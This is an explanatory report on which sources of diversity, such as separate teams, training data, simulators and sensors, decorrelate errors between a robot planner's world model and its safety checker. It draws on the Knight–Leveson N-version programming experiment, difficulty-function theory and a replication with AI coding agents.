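# Which sources of diversity decorrelate errors between world models

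## What are the planner's and the checker's world models, and what is a common-mode error?

Many robots and self-driving cars have a *planner*, which chooses actions by predicting their results. Planners make mistakes, so engineers often add a *checker*, a separate part that predicts the results of the planner's choice and can reject it before the machine moves. Each relies on a *world model*, which is whatever a system uses to represent the present situation and predict what follows from an action. The checker can catch the planner's mistakes only if the two world models have different errors.

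To get a checker whose errors differ from the planner's, a company can give the checker to a separate team, retrain the same network from a different random starting point, change the network's design, train it on other data, replace it with a simulator built on equations, or connect it to other sensors. All of these produce two visibly different models, but it is harder to say which produce different errors, because hardly anyone has measured this on robots or cars. Most of the evidence comes from software experiments, image classifiers, and weather, climate and epidemic forecasting, and some of it transfers poorly to robots and cars.

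### Inside a world model

The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a world model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. But a robot has only sensor readings, not direct access to the current state. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the history *h* of what the system has observed and done so far. A function *f* can compress that history into an internal state, *s* = *f*(*h*), from which the model predicts the next several steps under a candidate sequence of actions. This internal state is the *state estimate*, the world model's account of how things are now. The *dynamics model* makes the predictions by taking the present state and an action and returning the next state. The state can be a list of object positions, a grid of occupied and free cells, or a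 string of numbers that no person can read, so the model doesn't need to produce a picture.

A *learned world model* gets its predictions from a neural network that engineers fitted to data. A *physics-based simulator* computes them from equations that people wrote down, for instance for motion, friction and contact. (Wang and colleagues reserve the term "world model" for learned and hybrid models. A simulator counts here too, since a checker can run on one.)

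The two kinds of model mix more than their names suggest. A model's *lineage* is the data, code, specifications, tools and people it derives from. Weather forecasters reconstruct past weather by fitting a physics-based model to observations, and they call the result a *reanalysis*. A neural network trained on a reanalysis may contain no equations of the atmosphere, but its lineage includes the physics-based model, and it may have learned some of that model's errors.

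### How a check runs

Eze and Crick (2026) built a small, complete example in *Verify2Act*, using a cheap robot arm and four coloured blocks. The planner, GPT-4o, a commercial model that takes images and text, proposed three candidate plans at a time. A learned world model predicted the scene after each move in each plan, and a scoring network compared these predictions with set limits. To pass, each predicted scene had to follow coherently from the one before, and the plan's overall score, which included how well the final scene matched the instruction, had to reach 0.5. If any plans passed, the arm carried out the best one. If none passed, the planner generated new proposals, at most twice. After that, the system carried out an unapproved plan, so the checker could delay a plan but not ultimately block it. In one run, the instruction was to put the red block to the left of the blue one.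 The world model predicted that the first plan would not leave it there, and the system took the second.

With the checker, the number of episodes with wrong plans fell from 4 of 60 to none. Successful episodes rose from 32 to 50, but catching wrong plans can explain at most four of the 18 extra successes. The rest came from fewer slips in grasping and placing, perhaps because the checker favoured plans that were easier to carry out, or perhaps by luck.

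Eze and Crick also ran the loop with a different learned world model in the checker, and its verdict barely predicted whether a plan would succeed. Approved plans succeeded 59% of the time and unapproved ones 67%. Only three of the 60 plans were wrong, so the checker had few errors to catch.

Checkers of this kind already run on public roads. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories from the company's generative model, and Waymo (2026) calls the layer independent and AI-based. "Independent" can mean that the layer runs separately or that its errors occur in different situations from the planner's, which is a much stronger property and does not follow from running separately.

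For the comparison with a limit, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, wrote out a formula. Their checker, the "safety supervisor", has its own simplified world model. A driving situation counts as acceptable while

R̂(*m*, Δ*t*) < R_max,

where *m* is the situation as the perception and localisation systems report it, R̂ is the estimated risk over the next Δ*t* seconds, and R_max is the highest risk the designers will accept. If the estimate goes over the limit and the planner fails to start a safety manoeuvre, the supervisor takes over. Everything in this test passes through *m*. An obstacle that is missing from *m* adds nothing to R̂, however low the designers set R_max.

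### The glass door

This report uses an invented example from here on. A warehouse robot has to carry a crate to the next aisle, and the short route goes through a doorway with a closed glass door. The robot's camera doesn't detect the glass, and the image shows the aisle behind it. So the planner's network marks the doorway as free floor, and the planner picks a straight path through it.

Suppose the doorway is also empty in the checker's world model. When the checker receives the plan, it predicts the robot's position for every tenth of a second and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. The smallest distance is 40 cm, to the door frame. This is above the 20 cm minimum, so the checker accepts the plan. Its computation is correct given its inputs, but the robot still drives into the glass, as it would have without a checker. It may even hit the glass faster if someone raised the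 speed limit because there was a checker.

This is a *common-mode error*, an error that the planner and the checker both make in the same situation, so that the check does not reveal it. The two can also be wrong at the same time in different ways, and then the check may still stop the plan. If the checker also misses the pane but wrongly predicts that the crate will catch on the frame, it rejects the plan and the door is not damaged. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) cite studies of character recognition from the late 1990s which similarly concluded that the value of diversity depends on whether simultaneous failures are identical, as well as on how often they happen.

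Glass is a hazard for robots. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2 km of robot driving in and around buildings. In some of the scenes they show, a planner without glass detection drew paths straight through physical panes. They explain that a camera facing a pane mostly receives the scene behind it or a reflection. In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies ran into bus shelters in Chicago within three days, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. Government Technology reported that city agencies had confirmed that both robots made first contact with the glass but were still asking the companies what had led to it, so the crashes are not evidence that the sensors missed anything.

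### Three places to be wrong

The missing pane is an error in the **state estimate**, the part of a world model that Wang and colleagues describe as what exists and where it is. Guo and colleagues set two conditions for a map made of small cells. Every cell that contains glass must be marked occupied, and every cell that contains no surface must be marked free. A checker that breaks the first condition approves collisions, while one that breaks the second blocks good routes and eventually gets switched off.

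The **dynamics model** can be wrong even when the state estimate is right. Say the robot detects the door and plans to stop half a metre short of it. Its engineers fitted the model to runs with empty crates. Today the crate is full and the floor is wet, so the robot needs a metre more to stop than the model predicted.

A world model also has a **list of things that it represents or counts as harm**. If the model has categories for racks, people and forklifts but none for transparent surfaces, no sensor reading, however good, can put the pane on its map. And if the system scores a run as a success whenever the crate arrives undamaged, a plan that shatters the door with the robot's bumper can pass even when every prediction is correct. *Verify2Act* contains a milder real case. Eze and Crick trained the checker's world model in a simulated copy of the workspace that has blocks but no arm. The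 simulation represents a move as a block going to its target with some random placement error. All ten failures of the full system were slips in grasping or placing, and this world model could not represent a failed grasp. Leaving out the arm was a sensible simplification for checking plans, but it meant that the check could never find failures of that kind.

Distinguishing these places matters because a checker can differ from the planner in one and share the other two. The *Verify2Act* checker looks very different from its planner. The planner is a large commercial model, while Eze and Crick trained the checker's world model only on data from MuJoCo, a physics-based simulator, which is therefore part of its lineage. Yet both start from the same camera frame. For the checker, the system fits the blocks' positions to patches of colour in that frame, then renders a clean picture of the fitted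 scene. A glass tumbler among the blocks would presumably not appear in that picture.

The driving design of Törngren and colleagues has a similar channel. The planner sends the supervisor a list of nearby objects, their expected intentions, and its planned trajectory. The supervisor needs some of this to judge the plan, but to the extent that it uses the list as its own state estimate, it also misses whatever the list omits. Törngren and colleagues want the supervisor to have additional sensors of its own.

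### Seven checkers for one door

Suppose the warehouse's owner can choose among seven checkers. None of them changes everything.

| Candidate checker | What differs from the planner | What the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, new random seed | Starting weights, order of training examples | Camera, training data, design, list of things represented |
| Another architecture | Design of the network | Camera, training data, list of things represented |
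| Network trained at other sites | Training data | Camera, design, labelling rules |
| Physics-based simulator | Dynamics model | State estimate, if the planner supplies it |
| Model fed by lidar | Sensor behind the state estimate | Dependence on light, list of things represented |
| Model fed by ultrasound | Sensor, and sound in place of light | Dynamics model, list of things represented |
| Model from another team | People and code, possibly much more | Specification, public data, suppliers, sensors |

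The simulator is the easiest to overrate, because its equations may describe the robot's motion to the millimetre. But if it starts from the planner's state estimate, and that estimate wrongly shows a doorway as empty, it will simulate the robot rolling through without a collision.

Lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, is a different sensor from a camera but also relies on light. Guo and colleagues note that the pulse may go through a glass pane, bounce off at an angle or come back too weak to count. *TOPGN* (2024), which describes a lidar-based detector for transparent obstacles, reports that whether lidar registers the glass depends on the pane's inclination, material and thickness. Ultrasound avoids this problem because sound reflects off glass, but it has a different weakness. In *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*,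 Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025) report that an ultrasonic sensor mounted on a small drone became less reliable as the drone faced the pane less squarely.

The three candidates that keep the camera can help only if the image contains some trace of the pane, which it often does. Guo and colleagues find glass with a camera and a segmentation network, which outlines objects in an image. A slimmed-down version of their network found 83% of the glass in one public image collection and 92% in another. So the warehouse robot's error may come more from its network than from its camera, and another network could in principle avoid it.

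It is less clear whether another network would. In *World Action Verifier*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) doubt checks that measure the disagreement among several learned models. They write that such checks "often inherit the blind spots" of the model under test, working reasonably well where training data are plentiful but poorly where data are scarce, which is where the checks are needed. Liu and colleagues use their method to choose which data a robot should collect next, not to veto plans. Their doubt still applies to vetoing plans, because both uses depend on spotting a wrong prediction before the robot acts on it.

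The seven candidates draw on five sources of diversity: separate teams, seeds and architectures, training data, physics-based versus learned simulators, and sensors. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend most of these to builders of autonomous vehicles, citing the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems without diversity failed in the same way as the primary ones. They also warn against assuming that diverse parts fail independently. A table by Törngren and colleagues assigns every kind of fault to at least one channel that must detect it during driving, except common-cause faults, in which one cause disables both channels. Engineers have to guard against these faults before the vehicle moves, because the system can't be expected to notice them while it runs.

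## How is shared error measured, and why do separately built models fail together?

The warehouse's owner can compare candidate checkers by running each one alongside the planner and recording each model's errors. A checker with a veto is useful only when a plan would do harm, so each test case is a situation paired with a plan that would do harm there. A model fails on the case if it predicts that the plan is safe. False alarms are a separate problem and aren't counted here.

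Write 1 for every failure and 0 for every correct warning. If the planner's world model fails on a share p_A of the cases and the checker's on a share p_B, then

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + covariance.

The covariance is the average of the product of the two records minus the product of their averages, so the equation holds for any two models. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the equation for two programs whose behaviour on every input is known. Independence is the special case in which the covariance is zero. Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming independence and multiplying the two failure rates. The assumption is attractive because it implies, without millions of tests, that two models that each miss one harmful plan in a thousand would both miss only one in a million.

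### Measures of shared error

Suppose the planner fails on 100 of 10,000 cases, the checker fails on 100, and they fail together on 40. If their failures were independent, we would expect them to fail together on only one case.

The **phi correlation** rescales the covariance so that failure records with different failure rates become easier to compare:

φ = (P(both fail) − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

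It is 0 under independence and 1 if the two models fail on exactly the same cases. Here it is 0.39.

**Error inconsistency** is the share of cases where exactly one of the two models is right, so two classifiers that give different wrong labels to the same photograph count as consistent on it. It equals p_A + p_B − 2P(both fail), where p_A and p_B are the models' failure rates, and is 1.2% here. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) uses it to compare image classifiers. Because a change in accuracy alone can change error inconsistency, the paper makes most of its comparisons among models that were 74–78% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

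The **effective number of models** comes from averaging. If *n* models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the error of their average has a variance (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times that of one model. Independent models would bring it down to 1/*n*. The *n* correlated models are therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten models with ρ = 0.3 are worth 2.7, and no number of further models with the same correlation gets the total above 3.3. This is a natural measure for a weather forecaster who averages many models. A checker isn't averaged with the planner, though. It vetoes, so the effective number does not translate into a number of missed plans.

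Three invented pairs show how these measures can mislead.

| Pair | Both fail | φ | Error inconsistency | Effective number | Planner's failures that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate models, some overlap | 0.40% | 0.39 | 1.2% | 1.4 | 40% |
| Good planner, careless checker | 0.10% | 0.09 | 9.9% | 1.8 | 100% |
| Shared blindness to glass | 0.35% | 0.02 | 9.5% | 2.0 | 7% |

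In the second pair, the planner fails on 0.1% of cases, and the checker fails on 10%, including every case where the planner does. This checker catches none of the planner's failures, yet it scores better than the first checker on φ, inconsistency and effective number. When two models have very different failure rates, φ stays far below 1, even if one model fails on every case where the other does.

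The last column comes closest to what the owner wants to know. Hardware engineers use a related figure, the β-factor, the probability that when one channel fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites a range of 0.07 to 0.4, for which some data exist. He also asks whether the factor stays constant as components improve. If engineers mostly remove the faults that only one channel has, a growing share of the remaining failures will be joint. He found little hard evidence either way, so a figure measured on last year's models may be too low for this year's.

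Even the last column is misleading for the third pair. In 99.9% of its cases, each model fails independently 5% of the time, and a failure means the robot scuffs a carton. The other 0.1% are glass doors, and both models fail on every one. Because scuffed cartons make up most of the failures, φ is only 0.02, and the checker catches 93% of the planner's failures overall but none of those at glass doors.

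The most serious weakness of all these measures is that an average correlation can be low even when the models share the rare failures that do the damage. Sorting the cases by kind before counting fixes this. Littlewood and colleagues show that the covariance then has two parts. One arises because some kinds of case are harder for both models, and the other from overlap within each kind. In the glass example, the first part accounts for all of the covariance. Littlewood and colleagues also suggest a cautious figure for regulators, calculated by multiplying the two failure rates within each kind of case, weighting each product by how often that kind occurs, and adding up the results. They treat this as a lower bound on the joint failure rate, since they expect some overlap within most kinds too. For the third pair, the lower bound is 0.35%, which happens to be the true rate, while multiplying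 the overall failure rates gives 0.26%.

### Why independent building is not enough

Errors can covary because two builders copied from each other or used the same faulty part, but models can also fail together when their builders had no contact at all. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They doubted that a single correlation number could capture the problem, because the chance of a joint failure varies from input to input, so they used a function instead.

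Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that a given process might produce. For each case *x*, the *difficulty function* θ(*x*) is the share of those programs that fail on *x*. They called it the intensity of coincident errors, and the name "difficulty" came later.

1. Fix a case *x* and draw two programs independently. Each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
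2. In use, nobody knows which case will come next. Averaging over the cases, weighted by how often they occur, gives P(both fail) = E[θ²], while each program alone fails at the rate E[θ].
3. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. So P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what we would expect if failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all the cases that occur in use are equally hard. That is unlikely for most real tasks, so on average, independently written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

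The effect can be large. Say that 99% of the warehouse's cases have difficulty 0.001 and 1%, the glass doors among them, have difficulty 0.5. A model from this process fails at a rate of

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599.

Two models built independently by the process both fail at a rate of

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025.

Independence would give 0.00599², or 0.000036. The true joint rate is about 70 times higher, though neither builder has seen the other's work.

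This happens because a failure is evidence that the case is hard. When the planner fails, the chance that the case is a hard one rises from 1% to 83%, because most failures happen on hard cases. The checker's chance of failing on the same case therefore rises from 0.6% to 42%. Littlewood explains the same effect with two similar pumps in an emergency cooling system, following a hardware model that Hughes published in 1987. If one pump doesn't start, the conditions are probably stressful for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

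Shared errors still matter when programs are highly accurate. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of how difficult each input was, so they assumed a plausible distribution in which almost 99% of inputs caused no program to fail, and no input caused more than a tenth of the programs to fail. The average failure rate of a single program was 2 in 10,000. A majority vote needed 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gave five.

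Models can also fail together without sharing a mistake. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* describes programs that raise an alarm if any of several conditions holds. An error in one condition stays hidden whenever another condition raises the alarm. Suppose each of two programs makes an internal error with probability *e*, independently of the other, and let P₀ be the probability that no other condition would raise the alarm. Then each program visibly fails at the rate P₀*e*, and both fail together at the rate P₀*e*², which is 1/P₀ times the rate expected if their visible failures were independent. At P₀ = 0.01, they fail together 100 times as often as expected, even though their internal errors are unrelated. A robot's collision check has much the same structure, since it rejects a plan if any obstacle is in the way. Two models may miss a glass pane in a doorway for unrelated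 reasons, but both errors stay hidden while a rack also blocks the doorway, and both are exposed when someone moves the rack.

### Moving the hard cases

The calculation so far gives both models the same difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If process A produces the planner and process B the checker, each case has two difficulties, and independent draws fail together on case *x* with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). Averaging as before gives

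P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance can be negative, unlike a variance. If the cases that are hard for A are easy for B, the two models can fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

Keep the numbers from the warehouse, but let the checker's hard 1% be a different 1%. Now 98% of cases are easy for both models and 2% are hard for exactly one of them. The joint failure rate is

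0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

about a third of the rate under independence and less than a two-hundredth of the rate for two models from the same process. Neither model has become any more accurate. Intermediate amounts of overlap follow from the same arithmetic.

| Planner's hard cases that are also hard for the checker | Joint failure rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
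| All | 0.0025 | 70 times |
| Half | 0.0013 | 35 times |
| One in ten | 0.00026 | 7 times |
| One in a hundred | 0.000036 | Equal |
| None | 0.000011 | 0.3 times |

Moving nine-tenths of the hard cases greatly lowers the joint rate but leaves it at seven times the independent rate. To match independence, the overlap has to fall to one in a hundred, the level expected by chance. Improving the checker on easy cases does almost nothing. Even if it never failed on them, the joint rate in the first row would still be 0.0025.

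A source of diversity helps to the extent that it changes which cases are hard, and counting the builders' changes doesn't measure this. Feldt (1998) restates Littlewood and Miller's theorem that the more development decisions two methods make differently, the smaller the chance of coincident failures. Feldt repeats their warning that this holds on average over all possible programs and inputs, and may not hold for particular ones. A count also gives a new programming language the same weight as a new sensor, though the sensor seems far more likely to matter when the hard case is a glass door.

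Reducing joint failures takes accuracy as well as diversity. A checker that fails on a random half of all cases, hard or easy, has failures independent of the planner's (φ = 0). But the two fail together at a rate of 0.5 × 0.00599 ≈ 0.003, which is worse than the 0.0025 from a second model of the planner's own kind. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, in general, a pair from methods A and B can be worse than two models from method A if B is much less reliable. A mixed pair is only guaranteed to fail together no more often than the average of an A–A pair and a B–B pair, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative.

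The better-than-independent result may rarely be achievable. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in data from the Knight–Leveson experiment and a negative one in a second dataset, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. They suspect that negative correlation may be little more than a mathematical curiosity, and they saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

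Negative correlation does occur between individual faults, however. Bishop describes measurements on early versions of reactor-protection programs, in which the experimenters could switch each fault on separately. Some pairs of faults coincided far more often than independence predicts, and others far less. In the strongly negative pairs, one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's always produced a wrong 0. Since the correct answer can't be both, the two programs were never wrong together. Similarly, a checker whose only errors were false alarms would never be wrong at the same time as a planner whose only errors were missed obstacles, though the false alarms would stop the robot rather often.

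### What counts as a process

Both models assume that the builders work in isolation. Salako and Strigini (2013) relax this assumption in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*. A correction to the specification, a set of test cases or a shared dataset may affect both builders' models. If such an influence could have turned out differently, it adds covariance on each case to the covariance across cases.

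Suppose that engineers buy a model's training images from a supplier picked at random, and that half of the suppliers include glass doors in their collections. A model trained on images from those suppliers misses a particular glass door with probability 0.1, and a model trained on images from the others misses it with probability 0.9, so the average is 0.5. If the engineers pick a supplier separately for each of two models, both models will miss the door with probability 0.5² = 0.25. If they train both models on the same purchased images, the probability is the average of 0.1² and 0.9², or 0.41.

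If the owner learns that the purchased collection has no glass in it, the purchase is no longer random and the door's difficulty is 0.9. Given that difficulty, the two models' failures on this door are independent again, so both miss it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Salako and Strigini make a similar observation about developers who went to similar schools and read the same reference books. The original Eckhardt–Lee model can represent these developers' common blind spots as cases of high difficulty, without assuming any contact between the teams.

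A "process" is therefore whatever the analyst holds fixed, and that choice affects what a measurement can show. Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate difficulty for a new software project, because doing so would take many independently written programs. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, could explore it only because they had 36,123 programs written to one specification. Difficulty is easier to estimate for learned world models, because an engineer can rerun the same training script twenty times and count the failures on each case. But all twenty runs share one dataset, so the count estimates how hard a case is *given those data*. It can't show whether other data would have made the case easy.

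Complete isolation isn't always best, either. In the supplier example, giving both builders a collection known to contain glass doors lowers the joint probability to 0.1² = 0.01, compared with 0.25 for separate random purchases. Salako and Strigini make a similar argument about corrections to a specification, which may make failures more correlated but still leave the whole system more reliable. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike.

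The models make two further assumptions that fit robots less well than they fit a reactor's shutdown system. The first is that the mix of cases is given, but a robot's planner partly decides which plans the checker sees. The second is that cases are independent draws. A robot that approaches a glass door for five seconds and runs its check ten times a second makes fifty checks. If the pane is invisible in the first frame, it is probably invisible in the next, so these are not fifty independent chances to notice the glass. For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a long stretch of operation, such as a whole mission, as a single case.

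The difficulty function describes a population of models, but the warehouse has only one planner and one checker. If both are deterministic, each either always fails on a given case or never does. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example with four possible programs and five possible inputs, in which two programs drawn at random fail together at an average rate of 0.0037. The rates for individual pairs, calculated from their table, vary widely, and no possible pair has a rate of 0.0037. In 42% of draws, the two programs have no failures in common. In 36%, they fail on exactly the same inputs, at a rate of 0.0085.

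Eckhardt and Lee acknowledge that two particular programs may never fail together, even if pairs built by the same process do on average. The average is the right guide for an owner who is still deciding what kind of checker to order. Once the checker is installed, the owner has to measure how often that particular checker and the planner fail together.

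## Do separate development teams make separate mistakes?

Of the seven candidate checkers, the one built by another team differs from the planner in the most ways. Engineers were already relying on separate development in the 1980s. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Around Gothenburg, two programs controlled railway points and signals, and any difference between them turned the signals red. Such pairs are vulnerable to common-mode errors, as are a planner and its checker.

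In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system compares the results or takes a vote. Its supporters expected the teams' errors to be unrelated. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

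Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all for the same task from an aerospace company. Given up to 100 simulated radar echoes, each program had to check fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then decide whether to unlock an interceptor missile.

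Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other but let them consult any book, because two companies might also use the same books. They answered questions by e-mail, and when a question exposed a flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. A program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set, because a shared set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

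They then ran every program on the same million random inputs. A program returned 241 true-or-false values for each input, and it failed if it crashed or if any value differed from a reference program's. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events happened every ten minutes, the test would cover about twenty years of use.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight of the 27 programs failed. Knight and Leveson did not publish the number of shared failures expected under independence. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives it as 127, which matches the published failure rates. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher.

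Every shared fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, which suggests that the overlap was not just a result of classmates thinking alike. They also reported how many failures each pair of a Virginia program and an Irvine program shared, so their data can stand in for a planner from one team and a checker from another. Across the whole table, an Irvine program failed on 2.5% of the inputs on which a Virginia program had failed. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been 0.08%. A checker from the other university would therefore have caught more than 97% of the planner's failures, but missed 30 times as many as it would have if failures were independent.

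Individual pairs were very different from this average.

| Planner (Virginia) | Checker (Irvine) | Planner's failures | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Planner's failures that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 8 | Program 20 | 323 | 323 | 0.3 | 100% |
| Program 7 | Program 14 | 71 | 71 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Program 3 | Program 20 | 2,297 | 325 | 2 | 14% |
| Program 6 | Program 22 | 1,149 | 15 | 11 | 1% |
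| Program 9 | Program 20 | 53 | 0 | 0.05 | 0% |

Of the 90 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 54 had no failures in common. So an owner who orders a checker from another team may get a nearly perfect check or a useless one, and the distance between the teams' offices doesn't help predict which.

### The critics and the reply

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the result for years. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed the method with Liming Chen in the 1970s, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

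The critics called the programming casual and the testing inadequate, and they conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment. They added that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates existed, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs. Another complaint was that the programmers were students, not professionals. However, one Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program shared failures with the program of a Virginia student who had none.

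Later experiments partly support both sides. Bishop reports that a flight-control project with a stricter process ended with about 0.05 faults per thousand lines of code, compared with roughly 3 for Knight and Leveson's programs. But a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities again rejected independence, and John Kelly, one of the critics, was among its researchers. A stricter process leaves fewer faults, but the critics had not measured whether the remaining faults cause failures in different situations.

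In their own study of six programs in six languages, they found a single identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that a count of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together, a figure the published papers on the study did not report. They also doubted that the programs differed much, because the 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and even the intermediate values to compute. Later testing of the six programs turned up five more faults, two of which were identical. Five faults are very few, but a larger share of identical faults is what one would expect if testing removes mistakes unique to one program faster than shared ones.

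The most important objection for a robot is to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, complained that they counted a system as failed whenever a majority of its programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no usable answer has also failed. That is right for an aircraft that needs an answer to stay in the air. But a warehouse robot can stop safely when its two programs disagree, so they do no harm if they are wrong in different ways. On that view, the 2.5% above is an upper limit. How much lower the true figure would be depends on what the two models compare, since detailed predictions can be wrong in many different ways, while a checker that only accepts or rejects can let a bad plan through in only one way.

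### Why the programs failed together

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to the code and found two kinds of cause.

Some programmers made equivalent errors in the same difficult part of the problem, without copying from each other. For instance, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, which fits the difficulty function's account of why separately written programs fail together.

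In other cases, the programmers had made different errors, sometimes in unrelated parts of their programs, but the programs still failed on the same inputs. This puzzled Knight and Leveson at first. Brilliant and colleagues attribute it to special cases among the inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once. Bishop describes an example closer to robotics, from the NASA experiment, in which programs computed a vehicle's acceleration from redundant sensors. A module in each program first identified broken sensors, and two programs had dissimilar faults in this module. Both faults were likely to show when a sensor's status changed, so the programs failed together in bursts. Two robot perception systems with unrelated bugs could likewise fail together when, say, dirt covers a lens.

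Programs can also share a mistake but rarely fail together. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs used limited precision and got borderline cases wrong. This fault made each of the four programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. The mistakes that two teams have in common are therefore a poor guide to how often their programs will fail together.

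Bishop thinks the missile task may exaggerate the problem. Like the alarm programs described earlier, its specification joins many conditions with "or", and he estimates that the resulting hidden errors could raise coincident failures to ten or a hundred times the independent rate. Engineers therefore can't assume that the tenfold excess applies to other systems. But hidden errors can't be the whole explanation, since the NASA programs had little room for them and common failures still limited how much those programs gained from voting.

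Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably not reduce faults of this kind by much. Trying major differences was expensive in 1990.

### The experiment again, with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile specification to AI coding agents, which are language models that can write, run and correct code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models from several developers and three programming languages in 69 ways, and got one program from each combination. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran those 48 on a million random inputs.

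Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 produced 429 coincident failures, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. This excess is smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986, mostly because of one very bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps between it and the other programs make up about 85 of the expected 115. Ron and colleagues counted 419 coincident failures among the Rust programs, where 5 were expected, and 419 among the Pascal programs, where 3 were expected.

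Using different programming languages hardly reduced shared failures. In 146 cross-language pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs (55%) they failed on exactly the same inputs. The figure for same-language pairs works out to 40 of 64 (62%). Using different agent systems helped slightly more, with identical failures in 55% of pairs across systems and 65% within one.

These counts of matching pairs fit only one grouping. Sixteen of the 21 failing programs (four in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust) failed on exactly the same inputs, and two others shared a different set of failing inputs.

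The main cause was an elementary geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 8.

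A smaller group of failures involved measuring angles. Programs by one Gemini model measured the angle the other way round from the reference program, which again makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does under limited precision. Students in the 1980s and language models in 2026 therefore both made mistakes with the same comparison rule.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is fair for the angles, because the specification leaves the direction open. It is less convincing for the circle fault, which their own analysis classes as an implementation error. The circle condition seems clear enough, and the wrong method is the first one that comes to mind.

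The choice of builder did affect correctness. Every agent system except OpenAI's Codex produced programs that failed. The eleven admitted Codex programs got all one million inputs right. Any of them would have been an excellent checker for the other systems' programs, but this is because they were correct rather than because they made different errors.

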